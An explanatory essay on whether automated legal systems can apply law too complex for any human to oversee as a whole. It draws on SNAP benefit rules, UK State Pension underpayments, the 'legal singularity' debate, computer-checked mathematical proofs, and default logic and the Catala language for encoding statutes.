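# Can automated systems apply law too complex for human reviewers to oversee as a whole?

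## What it means for law to be too complex to oversee as a whole

Tax, welfare and immigration law contain thousands of rules that refer to one another, and no official or judge knows all of them. A legal framework is a body of rules, definitions, exceptions and cross-references that must be read together to decide a case. Governments now apply some of these frameworks with automated legal systems, software that takes the facts of a case and returns a legal result, with or without human sign-off. Some are rule engines, which run an encoding (a translation of the legal text into rules a computer can execute) and return the same result for the same facts. Others use a language model, an AI system trained on text that can read legal sources and answer questions about them directly. People disagree about whether either kind of system should apply law that no human reviewer can oversee as a whole.

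Even a single household's benefit from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main food aid program in the United States, shows where the difficulty comes from. In an invented family of four, the father arrived as a refugee, and the mother and two children are US citizens. The father earns $2,400 a month, the family's only income, and pays $1,200 in rent. The family's benefit depends on its net income, which a caseworker calculates by adding up the income that counts and subtracting the deductions that federal rules allow.

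Most of those deductions are in one section of the federal regulations, the eCFR's *Income and deductions*. The caseworker takes off 20 percent of gross earnings, then a standard deduction that varies with household size, then any shelter costs above half of the income that is left. For immigrants, though, the section sends her elsewhere. It contains cross-references (pointers from one provision to another) to § 273.4, on which immigrants are eligible, and to § 273.11(c), on how to treat the income of those who aren't. Suppose the father is ineligible. Under the method in Justia's *Mississippi Administrative Code*, the caseworker divides his income evenly among all four people, drops his own share and counts the rest. She divides the rent he pays in the same way. With a round $200 for the standard deduction, the two calculations look like this:

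| Monthly amounts | Father eligible | Father ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings that count | $2,400 | $1,800 |
| 20 percent earnings deduction | $480 | $360 |
| Standard deduction | $200 | $200 |
| Income before shelter costs | $1,720 | $1,240 |
| Rent that counts | $1,200 | $900 |
| Rent above half of that income | $340 | $280 |
| Net income | $1,380 | $960 |

The father's immigration status changes every line except the standard deduction, and in practice it can change that too, because the deduction depends on household size. The sentence that sets the shelter deduction doesn't mention immigration, but nobody can apply it to this family without first determining the father's status.

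The rules also contain exception chains, in which an exception has its own exception ("A, unless B, unless C"). For example, the caseworker deducts all of the excess shelter cost unless it is above a cap, but the cap doesn't apply if someone in the household is elderly or disabled. Some exceptions vary by state. The Missouri Department of Social Services' *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Manual* instructs caseworkers to divide an ineligible member's rent but not the standard utility allowance. A federal rule published in the Federal Register in 2000, *Food Stamp Program Noncitizen Eligibility and Certification Provisions*, let states count all, part or in some cases none of an ineligible immigrant's income, so the same family could have a different net income in another state.

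Other parts of the rules require judgement as well as arithmetic. If the mother occasionally earns a few dollars minding a neighbor's child, the caseworker ignores the money as long as it is too irregular to be "reasonably anticipated" and comes to no more than $30 in a quarter. The family can deduct childcare costs if the care is "necessary" for a parent to work. Terms like these, which take judgement to apply to a case, are called open-textured.

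Refugee status used to be enough to qualify the father, but the rules changed. A 2025 federal statute, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, limited eligibility for non-citizens to three groups, which exclude refugees until they become lawful permanent residents. In NCDHHS's *FNS 227 Non-Citizen Requirements* (2026), North Carolina's health department told its county offices to apply the new limit from February 1, 2026. For a family that applied in January and was still waiting in February, the county had to use the old rules for January's benefit and the new ones for February's. Families already in the program kept the old rules until their next recertification. The state also postponed related changes to the income and shelter rules for mixed households until it could update its computer system. Two families with identical facts could therefore be subject to different rules in the same month.

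### Length, interaction and uncertainty

People who call the law complex may mean its length, the interaction between its rules (how far the effect of one provision depends on others), or uncertainty of meaning, where competent readers disagree about what the words require. One can occur without another. A customs tariff can run to thousands of pages even though its rules interact very little, and lawyers can disagree widely about what a one-line duty to take reasonable care requires.

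Length is the easiest aspect of complexity to measure. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) compared yearly snapshots of federal statutes in the United States and Germany. In both countries, the statutes of 2018 had more than 1.5 times as many words as those of 1994. The main cause was the expansion of the welfare state, followed by the growth of tax law. *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) added regulations, the rules that agencies make under statutes. Between 1998 and 2019, US federal statutes grew from 15.2 to 21.4 million words, and federal regulations from 43.9 to 84.3 million. German federal statutes grew from 5.0 to 7.7 million.

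Length alone doesn't make the law too complex to oversee. The US total for 2019 is about 106 million words. At 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, one person could read all of it in about three and a half years, though much of it would have changed by then. Page counts can also mislead. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the UK government's bills, reported in *When laws become too complex* (2013) that the average UK Act grew from 17 pages in 1959 to 98 in 2009, while the number of Acts a year fell from 69 to 23. It attributed part of the growth in pages to white space, and pointed out that a short Act that refers the reader to complicated regulations doesn't simplify the law.

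Interaction is harder to measure. Katz and Bommarito (2013), in *Measuring the Complexity of the Law*, started from the effort it takes a reader to find a rule, absorb it and follow its references. They ranked each title (subject division) of the US Code, the compilation of federal statutes, separately by words per section, depth of nesting, variety of vocabulary, and the balance of references to and from other titles, then averaged the four ranks. Title 42, on public health and welfare, was the most complex with an average rank of 5.5, followed by Title 26, the tax code, with 9.75. Outterson (2013), in *Empirical proof health law is complex*, noted that the data were from 2010, before the Affordable Care Act was added to Title 42.

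The order of those two titles depends on whether variety is counted. In *The Impact of Cross-References on the Readability of the U.S. Internal Revenue Code*, Lasky (2019) objected that Title 42 scores high on variety only because it is a collection of unrelated statutes. Without that component, the tax code averages 3.33 and Title 42 averages 6.67, which reverses their order. Welfare and tax rank at the top either way. Consistent with this, Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues (2025) found in *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code* that Title 42 had grown from an insignificant title in the 1930s into the longest and one of the best connected.

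This interaction affects ordinary families too. Lasky describes a network analysis by Luttman, Monarchi and Nagy of a tax scenario from a speech by a former head of the US tax agency. The scenario involved a working married couple with children. Their situation involved 27 sections of the tax code. Another 229 sections referred to at least one of those 27, and together the 256 sections had 1,858 cross-references to one another.

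But references connect only part of the law. Coupette and colleagues found that nearly half of all sections in US federal statutes and regulations belonged to a single connected group in 2019, up from about 40 percent in 1998, while around 45 percent neither cited another section nor were cited by one. References also concentrate on a few prominent sections, so the law gets harder to navigate more slowly than one would expect from the number of references. However, the researchers counted only explicit references to numbered sections, so a section that relies on a term defined elsewhere, without citing the definition, can look isolated in their data when it isn't.

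Uncertainty of meaning is harder to measure, though some researchers have tried. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), a paper on auditing Greek legislation, reviews work by Osnabrügge and Vannoni that scores legislation for vagueness and complex syntax. It also cites Bussing and colleagues, who found that language models' scores for the complexity of bills correlate with experts' assessments. A vagueness score can flag a word like "necessary", but it can't determine whether a particular family's childcare is necessary.

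### Counting the cases

Nobody can check an interacting set of rules by going through every case, because there are too many cases. Suppose a benefit depends on thirty yes-or-no conditions. Each condition doubles the number of possible fact patterns, so there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. A reviewer who checked one pattern a second, day and night, would need about 34 years to finish, or almost 35,000 years if there were forty conditions.

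The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of rules. A set of n provisions forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a thousand provisions form 499,500 pairs, and the two provisions in any pair might conflict or change each other's effect. The same thousand provisions form more than 166 million groups of three. The US tax code has more than 1,900 sections, according to *Tax Code Analysis Tool 1.0* (Price, Bueno and colleagues, 2026), which makes at least 1.8 million pairs. Their tool maps the code as a network because it is hard to tell how a change in one section might affect the others.

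Both figures are upper limits, so it's easy to read too much into them. In the tax scenario above, 256 sections form 32,640 pairs, but the 1,858 cross-references can link at most 6 percent of them. A large number of fact patterns also doesn't make a rule hard to understand. A rule that gives a benefit to everyone who meets all thirty conditions, and to nobody else, is easy to understand even though it covers a billion patterns.

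Readers seem to struggle most with exceptions. Lasky gave 75 accounting students a set of tax scenarios, with sections of the tax code as their only reference material. Cross-references that expressed exceptions greatly reduced the students' accuracy, while other cross-references improved it slightly. The students had taken an introductory tax course, so the size of the effect may differ for experienced officials. Still, the result fits the counting, which suggests that thirty conditions become hard to survey when the effect of each one depends on the others. A computer can run through a billion patterns quickly, but someone still has to know the right answers.

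### Who supervises the law now

Supervision can mean three things here. Whole-system oversight is supervision by someone who understands how all the rules in a framework interact. Case review checks one decision, using only the rules and facts that bear on it. A system check examines the rules or software that produce many decisions, by testing, proof, sampling or legal audit. A supervisor who reworks the refugee family's figures is doing case review. If she samples decisions from across the state to find out how often they go wrong, she is doing a system check. For whole-system oversight, she would have to understand how the eligibility, income and shelter rules combine for every kind of household, and how amending any one of them would affect the rest.

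Probably no one has ever had that understanding of a large framework. Courts and agencies have always divided the work. In the North Carolina case, Congress changed the statute and the US Department of Agriculture issued guidance on it. The state wrote the manual, and county workers verify each applicant's status and decide the case. Quality control reviewers look for errors, and a federal court in Oregon extended the grace period during which states aren't liable for mistakes under the new rules. The court was resolving a dispute about that period, so it didn't need to know how a county divides a father's rent.

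Britain also splits up the drafting. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel drafts government bills, while departmental lawyers generally write the secondary legislation made under them. The Office counted more than 15,000 legal effects on existing legislation a year, or more than 30,000 including secondary legislation, and called the statute book "extremely difficult to map". The official online database was not fully up to date at the time.

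Law was too complex to oversee as a whole before computers were involved. Lasky quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who complained in 1947 that the words of the income tax act "dance before my eyes in a meaningless procession". The act was 137 pages long. So a lack of whole-system oversight doesn't by itself distinguish automated decisions from those officials have made for generations. But under the older arrangement, each part of the work had people who understood it and could be asked about it, which may or may not remain true with software.

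### Three separate questions

Arguments about automated law tend to treat three questions as one: whether a machine can reach the right result, whether anyone can tell that it has, and whether anyone can answer for the result by giving the family reasons it can use and correcting the decision if it is wrong.

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. Software could calculate the family's $960 correctly even if nobody at the agency could confirm the figure. An auditor might establish from a sample that a system gets 99 cases in 100 right, and still be unable to answer a father who asks about his own. A minister can accept responsibility for a system without knowing whether it works. Open-textured terms complicate all of these questions, because lawyers who disagree about what "necessary" means may also disagree about whether there is a single right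 result.

Supporters of automation argue that officials who work through a body of law one part at a time overlook provisions and treat similar cases differently, whereas software can apply every relevant rule to every case in the same way. They say that if the software proves more accurate than the officials, it should be used precisely because no person can survey all the rules.

The opposing argument is that people should be bound only by decisions that someone can explain, that they can contest, and that a supervisor can correct. Its proponents say this requires people who understand how the rules produced the result. They argue that if nobody can survey the rules, nobody can reliably explain, contest or correct the decisions, even with a more accurate machine.

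## The argument that machines can apply law no person can survey

Supporters of automation can put their case as an argument in four steps:

1. Some legal frameworks already exceed what officials can master, and the resulting errors wrong people.
2. Applying law is largely a matter of finding the relevant rules and following them through, which machines can do for millions of cases.
3. Someone can show that a result is correct without grasping the whole framework.
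4. Machines should therefore apply such law, even where no reviewer can survey it.

The conclusion also depends on the usually unstated assumption that whoever applies the law most accurately should apply it. Some critics would accept most of the argument but reject this assumption.

### The legal singularity and the microdirective

Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto, made the most ambitious version of this argument in *The Path of the Law* (2016). Using tax as his example, he predicted that taxpayers would come to rely less on standards, which a court applies after the event, and more on complex rules that they could query in advance. Today's "unwieldy, uncoordinated" tax systems would become "massively complex" but precise. Eventually every area of law would be completely specified, with an answer for any situation. He called this the legal singularity.

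The term "legal singularity" borrows from the technological singularity, the idea that machines will one day design ever more capable machines until people can no longer understand or control them. Alarie's version doesn't depend on this happening. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (Eliot, 2020) quotes him as writing that the legal singularity will arrive when more data and better methods of inference "make legal uncertainty obsolete". *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity* (Deakin and Markou, 2020) quotes his description of the resulting legal system as "beyond the complete understanding of any person". That prospect worries his critics, but Alarie thinks the law would be better for it.

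Alarie developed the idea of a legal singularity with Abdi Aidid in their 2023 book, *The Legal Singularity*. They expect law to reach "functional completeness", meaning that practically any legal question would have an immediate and just answer. In a University of Toronto news article about the book, also titled *The Legal Singularity*, they say the law would be far more complex in its specification yet far easier to know. Both could be true if people used an interface that hid the complexity. A taxpayer would ask a question and get an answer, much as a driver follows directions without studying the road network. Alarie adds that the technology is meant to help judges and lawyers, and that the singularity is better seen as a process of improvement than as a destination. Both men have a stake in the outcome, since Alarie co-founded Blue J Legal, a company that sells legal prediction software,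 and Aidid has worked there.

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Anthony Niblett, one of Alarie's co-founders, start from an old choice in lawmaking between rules and standards. Under a rule, such as a limit of 60 miles an hour, drivers know exactly what to do, but the limit is the same in fog as in sunshine. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", suits all conditions, but drivers have to guess how fast they may go. Montana once tried the standard, until the state's supreme court struck it down for giving drivers too little notice of what the law required, according to Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*.

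Casey and Niblett think machines will make the choice unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a goal, and a machine would translate it into a huge catalog of simple commands covering every possible situation. It would then send each person the one command that applies, which Casey and Niblett call a microdirective. For example, a driver who passed her test last year is on a wet road at dusk, in heavy traffic, and her dashboard shows a limit of 43. A minute after the rain stops, it shows 48. The driver behind her has twenty years' experience and gets a limit of 52.

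If the machine graded six factors, such as rain, light, traffic and the driver's experience, on a scale of one to ten, the catalog for that stretch of road would have a million entries. Nobody could read the whole catalog to see whether its entries make sense together, even though anyone can obey a single entry, such as a speed limit of 43.

### How often officials get it wrong

In SNAP, the food aid program that the refugee family applied to, the national payment error rate was 10.62 percent for the 2025 fiscal year, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments together, according to USDA (2026). USDA (2025) put the previous year's rate at 10.93 percent and noted that the rate doesn't measure fraud. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, pointed out that the newer figure mostly predates the 2025 statute that changed the rules for refugees.

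When USDA announced the rate, it didn't say what share of the errors came from complex rules, but complained that state accountability was "severely lacking". Feeding America (2026), a network of food banks, described the errors as unintentional mistakes by agencies coping with problems such as outdated technology and staff shortages. The differences between states suggest that management matters a good deal. Nebraska's rate was 5.9 percent under the same federal program, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025* (2026). USDA commended Nebraska for that figure, which still means about one dollar in seventeen. Complex rules may cause some errors that even a well-run agency can't avoid, but the published rates don't show how many.

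Britain's State Pension shows in more detail how the mistakes happen. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had underpaid an estimated 134,000 pensioners and owed an estimated £1,053 million to those it could trace, or about £8,900 each. These estimates were highly uncertain because the department was still reviewing cases. The earliest underpayment found dated from 1985.

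| Who was underpaid | Estimated number | Estimated arrears |
|---|---|---|
| People entitled to more through a spouse's or civil partner's record | 53,000 | £339 million |
| Widows and widowers who should have inherited more | 44,000 | £568 million |
| People due an increase at their 80th birthday | 37,000 | £146 million |

To assess a pension, a caseworker had to consult at least three computer systems, work out which rules applied and interpret them correctly. Only a small group of specialists fully understood the rules. The auditors thought some level of error was almost inevitable in these conditions. The same problems led to mistakes in the exercise meant to correct the underpayments.

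But the auditors didn't estimate what percentage of the errors complexity caused either, and the department's own analysis found two more mundane main causes. Caseworkers forgot to set reminders to review a pension, for example when a spouse reached pension age, and the department put new claims ahead of the reminders they did set. Computer Weekly read the report as tracing the errors to disjointed old computer systems. The errors also included 37,000 people who missed an increase that depended on their turning 80, which is easy to detect from a date of birth.

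The record supports the claim that officials' mistakes wrong many people, and software that reliably tracked dates would probably have prevented many of these errors. The National Audit Office recommended that the department consider automating more of the work. The case is good evidence for automating law that is too complex for front-line staff. But specialists did understand the State Pension rules, so it is much weaker evidence for automating law that is too complex for everyone.

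### Why not simplify the law?

If officials can't apply a law, the obvious remedy is to write a simpler one. Britain did this with the State Pension. For people who reach pension age from April 2016, the amount depends almost entirely on their own contributions, so a caseworker rarely has to look up a spouse's record.

A defender of automation can reply that the complicated parts often served a purpose. The old top-ups went to people without a full contribution record of their own, and 90 percent of those who claim the affected types of pension are women. Simpler law also does little for people already covered by the old rules. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated that the 94,000 underpaid pensioners still alive made up about 0.9 percent of people on the pre-2016 pension, which implies that roughly 10 million people were still on the old rules five years after the reform. Whatever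 Parliament does next, someone has to apply those rules correctly for decades.

This seems right, but it only justifies using machines to cope with complexity that already exists. Alarie forecasts that machines would allow tax law to become more complex than it is now. Legislators have at least one practical reason to leave out a new exception when officials have to apply it by hand. Software would remove that reason, and the law might then outgrow its human readers much faster than it has so far.

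### Following rules and judging cases

Much of the work on the refugee family's claim is finding rules and following them, from the father's status to the last deduction. A rule engine could do the same for every household in a state overnight, and it wouldn't overlook the exception to the shelter cap, as a tired person might.

Some people think most of law is like this. Deakin and Markou quote the physicist Max Tegmark, who describes the legal process as a computation that takes in evidence and laws and outputs a decision. They also quote the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote that computers would be well on the way to replacing judges if judges only applied clear rules to facts determined without bias.

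That "if" leaves out much of what courts do. Giovanni Sartor and Karl Branting, also quoted by Deakin and Markou, argue that no simple procedure for chaining rules or matching patterns can model judging, because judges have to find acceptable solutions in cases where the facts, the rules or the fit between them are controversial. They were writing in 1998 about much weaker systems, but their objection concerns the task, and better software doesn't remove the controversy. Davis, in *Artificial Wisdom?*, goes further. He grants that AI may come to outdo people at describing, predicting and persuading, but suggests that legal practice also requires moral judgement, which may in turn require a first-person point of view.

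The legal scholar Eugene Volokh answers objections of this kind by arguing that a machine should be judged by its output. If a computer diagnoses illness reliably, doctors should use it, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Similarly, if a system reliably writes opinions that people find sound, they should accept it however it produces them.

Volokh's test seems reasonable when a competent reader can tell a sound opinion from an unsound one. But the argument is about law that no reader can survey. An opinion on such law could be well reasoned and persuasive and still overlook an exception forty sections away that reverses the result. The test therefore works least well for the frameworks where supporters most want to use machines, unless there is some other way to establish that the output is correct.

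A more modest reply is that most tax and welfare cases are routine, so machines could decide those and pass the controversial ones to people. This is probably the most defensible form of the claim. But the software would have to identify the controversial cases, and a word like "necessary" looks the same whether or not anyone would dispute how it applies.

The argument is also somewhat unclear about which kind of machine would apply the law. In *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?*, a mostly friendly review of Aidid and Alarie's book, Alschner (2023) points out that they promise certainty but favor technology that deals in probabilities. Rule engines give definite answers, but turning messy law into logical rules is laborious and often impossible. Machine learning handles messy law better, but a model that classifies four out of five workers correctly can't establish for certain whether any one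 worker is an employee.

Aidid and Alarie's main proof of concept is probabilistic. *Engineered Autopoiesis*, a Cambridge working paper by Markou (2026), reports that their models were more than 90 percent accurate at predicting how courts would apply the economic substance doctrine, a rule of US tax law. Newer systems may well do better, but Markou mainly objects to treating prediction as the whole of legal reasoning. He and Simon Deakin had earlier distinguished two things that courts do: correcting past errors, which machine learning can plausibly imitate, and extending old categories to new situations, sometimes breaking with precedent. Markou also cites Reuben Binns's related point that a new precedent can overrule all the old ones, whereas a new data point is only added to the rest.

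This objection has less force against a language model that can read the new precedent than against a model trained only on past outcomes. For example, a model trained to predict the department's State Pension awards would have learned to underpay widows, yet it would have scored very highly on predictive accuracy.

### Proof without understanding

Mathematicians now regularly establish that a result is correct without understanding the whole system behind it. The best example for comparison with law is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Like a tax code, it consists of interlocking text that many people wrote over decades.

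Axiom Math, an AI company, announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Its staff directed dozens of AI agents as they rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step. The work took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel, the part of the program that does the checking, verified every logical step.

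A skeptic can trust the result without reading all 43.1 million lines, but must trust the kernel and confirm that the definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians take them to mean. The work also exposed mistakes in the published proof. Most were typographical or similarly minor, but 34 were noteworthy, and the most substantial concerned a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. This is an encouraging precedent for people who want machines to check a tax code.

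In November 2026 a committee of five physicists accepted a proof by OpenAI's model that Yang-Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. None of them claimed to fully understand the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the written proof was 1,147 pages long and the Lean version about a million lines. The physicists checked that the Lean version corresponded to the problem, which let them confirm what the model had proved without being able to follow how it did so.

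The example of mathematics is hard to extend to law because mathematicians agree on what counts as success. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a paper from Anthropic, another AI company, reports that its AI agents wrote 13 million lines of code in 11 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the theorem. The only Lean code that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anyone who remembers some algebra can read that statement and see that it is the right thing to prove.

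In mathematics, a computer can check a long proof that people don't understand against a short statement that they do. The equivalent statement for SNAP might be "this family receives the benefit that the law gives it". Before a computer could check that, someone would have to spell out what the law gives to every possible family, with all the exceptions and cross-references, which would mean encoding the entire framework. In law, the statement is therefore about as long as the thing it is supposed to check, and is open to the same doubts.

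Even mathematicians have trouble translating between prose and formal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean code and the accompanying paper in OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. In mathematics that is a nuisance, because a different proof of the same theorem is still a proof. But if an encoding of the SNAP rules is consistent and doesn't match the regulations, families get the wrong amount of money.

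Repairs raise a similar problem. When Axiom's team found a flaw in a published argument, they could prove the same theorem another way. A programmer who finds that two provisions contradict each other has no set result to work toward, so she has to choose which provision prevails, and that choice is normally for a legislature or a court.

Law has some test of correctness, since USDA couldn't publish error rates for SNAP without one. States review about 50,000 SNAP case files a year, and USDA reviews about half of them again, according to Fox 5 NY's *USDA*, a news report on the latest rates. Reviewers who take their time over a single file can usually say what the benefit should have been, at least where the answer is a matter of arithmetic. Researchers in France have used formal verification, the general technique Axiom uses, to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits, according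 to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

A supporter could build on this by dividing up the work. If a hundred lawyers each confirmed that one part of an encoding matched one part of the statute, and others confirmed the rules for combining the parts, a machine could do the rest, and nobody would need to understand the whole. This seems to work for frameworks whose drafters said clearly which provisions prevail over others. Where they didn't, the lawyers may agree about every part and still disagree about the result. The claim that correctness can be shown without overall understanding is true of some law, but it is least secure where provisions conflict or a word calls for judgement.

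### Ability and authority

Even if someone could prove that a machine applied a whole tax code correctly, it wouldn't follow that the machine should decide what anyone owes, because the ability to calculate a tax bill doesn't confer the authority to impose it. Deakin and Markou make this point through the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that a law's validity doesn't settle whether people should obey it, because its demands must still face moral scrutiny. They argue that a legal decision is an exercise of power, which is legitimate only if the process behind it meets society's expectations. They fear that moral scrutiny would mean little with AI judges.

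The natural reply is that a legislature can grant the authority. A county caseworker almost certainly doesn't understand the whole of SNAP, but she has authority because the law gives her the job. If Congress can give the job to her, it can presumably give it to software. This is a strong reply, and it shows that lack of overall understanding isn't enough to disqualify a decision-maker. It is harder to say whether law can still become too obscure to bind anyone, and the legal philosopher Lawrence Solum has built a thought experiment around that question.

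Weber (2019), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, accepts for the sake of argument that the technology works and asks what would be lost. He imagines software that answers any legal question with certainty but whose workings nobody can inspect. He gives two reasons for wanting law to be predictable. The first is that people can plan their lives around it, and the software would serve that purpose very well. The second is that predictable law restrains the government, because citizens who understand a rule can demand reasons for it and object if the reasons are bad, which they couldn't do if they knew only the software's answer.

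The new driver with a limit of 43 is in this position. She can plan her journey, but she can't tell whether the number reflects the rain, her inexperience or a decision by someone in government that a small reduction in crashes matters more than a few minutes of her time. She also can't easily join other drivers in complaining, because each has a different limit. Weber's other worry is this loss of common rules. Law traditionally treats citizens as members of a community who are subject to the same rules, and software that treats every person as a unique data point might leave them with little in common to argue about.

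Markou's working paper makes the more radical claim that a system of continuous prediction would be "no longer law", even if it kept all of law's vocabulary. He draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described law as autopoietic, or self-reproducing, because each decision builds on earlier ones and supplies material for later ones. Markou argues that law stays open to change because this process is slow, requires reasons and leaves room for interpretation. He calls these features "structured friction" and argues that continuous prediction would remove them. Discretion would move into the choice of training data and thresholds and into the handling of exceptions, where the public has less access to it than in a courtroom.

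Aidid and Alarie had already answered some earlier critics, including Deakin and Markou. As Markou reports it, they accuse those critics of defending complexity for its own sake, and of a kind of elitism in which lawyers decipher the law and everyone else has a minor role. They add that computational law uses the same materials as ordinary legal reasoning, established rules and facts. Markou says this misses his objection, which is about how law renews itself, not about any special quality in human reasoning. He agrees that existing legal systems are slow, expensive and hardest on those who can least afford them.

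His objection is strong against the complete legal singularity, but few governments are proposing that. It is much weaker against software that calculates a shelter deduction under a published regulation, with a right of appeal to a person. Alarie, who originated the idea of the legal singularity, also seems to have moved toward a middle position. According to the publisher's page, his latest book, *Superjustice* (Oxford University Press, 2026), written with Samuel Becher, offers a blueprint for "hybrid human and AI justice". That leaves open what humans could contribute if the law were beyond anyone's understanding.

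The State Pension case doesn't fit either side's argument well. Friction didn't protect the pensioners, some of whom were underpaid for decades even though the rules were, in principle, open to interpretation and appeal. The department's own checks also missed the problem. Its quality reviews looked mainly at recent changes to a case, such as a new address, and its sampling couldn't detect errors that made up such a small share of each year's spending. The department began to investigate after individual pensioners came forward and Steve Webb, a former pensions minister, and Tanya Jefferies, a journalist, sent it examples. They could do that because people outside the department could work out what some of the pensioners should have been getting.

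## Law written as code, and the errors made in writing it

A rule engine can apply only the rules that lawyers and programmers have encoded. Running those rules on a case is quick and fairly reliable. The best-known failures of coded law came instead from errors in the encoding, in the data, or in officials' understanding of what the law allowed.

### A statute in one line

Suppose a legislature creates a heating grant in four sections:

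1. A household with an income below $2,000 a month receives a heating grant of $100 a month.
2. Section 1 does not apply to a household whose rent includes heating.
3. Section 2 does not apply if a member of the household is 75 or older.
4. Section 3 does not apply to a household in a care home.

This is an exception chain, with a rule and three levels of exception. To encode it, a programmer gives each condition a name that can be true or false, then writes the whole statute as one line of logic:

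> grant = low income AND NOT (heating included AND NOT (older member AND NOT care home))

Each "and not" is one level of exception, and the engine works outward from the innermost brackets. For example, a woman of 80 lives alone in a rented flat on $1,500 a month, and her rent includes heating. She later moves to a care home, but nothing else about her case changes.

| Step | In her flat | In the care home |
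|---|---|---|
| Section 4 (care home) | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| Section 3 (75 or older) | Applies | Blocked by section 4 |
| Section 2 (heating included) | Blocked by section 3 | Applies |
| Section 1 (low income) | Applies | Blocked by section 2 |
| Grant | $100 | $0 |

For each case it decides, a rule engine can produce a trace, which is a record of every step it took to reach the result.

Four yes-or-no conditions make 16 possible fact patterns, five of which lead to a grant, so anyone could check this encoding by hand in a few minutes. It is still easy to get wrong. If a programmer reads "75 or older" as "older than 75", the program will run without an error message but refuse the grant to some people until their 76th birthday.

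### Rules that hold until something defeats them

In ordinary logic, a new fact never removes a conclusion. If all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, then Socrates is mortal, whatever else we learn about him. In law, a new fact can remove a conclusion. The woman in the example was entitled to $100 until one more fact about her became known. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic. Default logic is a precise form of it, in which a rule holds unless an exception defeats it.

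Logicians write a default as a : b / c, which means that if a is true, and b is consistent with everything known, then c follows. In the heating statute, ignoring the later sections, a is "the household has a low income", b is "the rent doesn't include heating" and c is "pay the grant". Nobody has to prove b. A low-income household gets the grant as long as nothing in the file contradicts b, so a missing fact can decide a case. A refinement called prioritized default logic also ranks the defaults, so a drafter can specify which of two conflicting rules prevails.

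Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, use section 121 of the US tax code, on the sale of a home, to show why this suits statutes. Paragraph (a) exempts the gain from income tax if the seller owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years. Paragraph (b) caps the exemption at $250,000, raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples, and removes the exemption from anyone who used it on another sale in the previous two years. A single owner with a gain of $300,000 pays tax on $50,000 of it, a qualifying couple with the same gain pays no tax, and a single owner who used the exemption eighteen months ago pays tax on the full gain. A reader who stopped after paragraph (a) would wrongly conclude that neither single owner owes tax.

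Programmers usually do the reverse, listing the special cases first and the general case last. A programmer could rearrange section 121 to fit, but then no part of her program would match any one paragraph of the statute. When Congress amended a paragraph, she would have to work out again which lines to change. Default logic lets her keep the rules in the order the legislature wrote them.

### From the British Nationality Act to Catala

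People have treated statutes as logic since at least the 1950s. In 1956 the American lawyer Layman Allen used a handwritten table of true and false values to show that two sections of the US tax code were equivalent. Thirty years later Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues encoded the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a language in which a programmer states rules and the computer tries to prove a conclusion from them. Their program determined whether a person qualified for British nationality.

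Sergot's team had trouble with negation. The British Nationality Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as having been born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows otherwise. The baby is therefore a citizen by default, but may stop being one if the parents turn up. The team recognized this as nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. According to Merigoux and colleagues, the large organizations that run legal software never widely adopted logic programming, partly because translating law into code is hard and lawyers and programmers had so little contact.

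Those organizations wrote large amounts of ordinary code instead. The French income tax ran on a system designed in 1990, with 80,000 lines in an in-house language that only a handful of experts could audit. *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) lists 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, for various French benefits, and 1.3 million lines of Java for unemployment benefit.

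At French agencies, lawyers typically translated the law into a detailed prose specification, and programmers then translated the specification into code, often without ever looking at the statute. In interviews at one large agency, Merigoux and colleagues learned that the specification was often ambiguous, so programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers also wrote the test cases, but budget cuts limited how many they could write. Mistakes could enter at either translation, and the lawyers who might have recognized a legal mistake couldn't read the code.

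Catala, a language designed by Merigoux and colleagues, removes one of the translations between law and code. A lawyer and a programmer work together to write the code for each article of law directly beneath its text. Catala has default logic built in, so an exception in one article can modify a rule in another without anyone rewriting the rule. The lawyer watches and raises objections but isn't expected to program.

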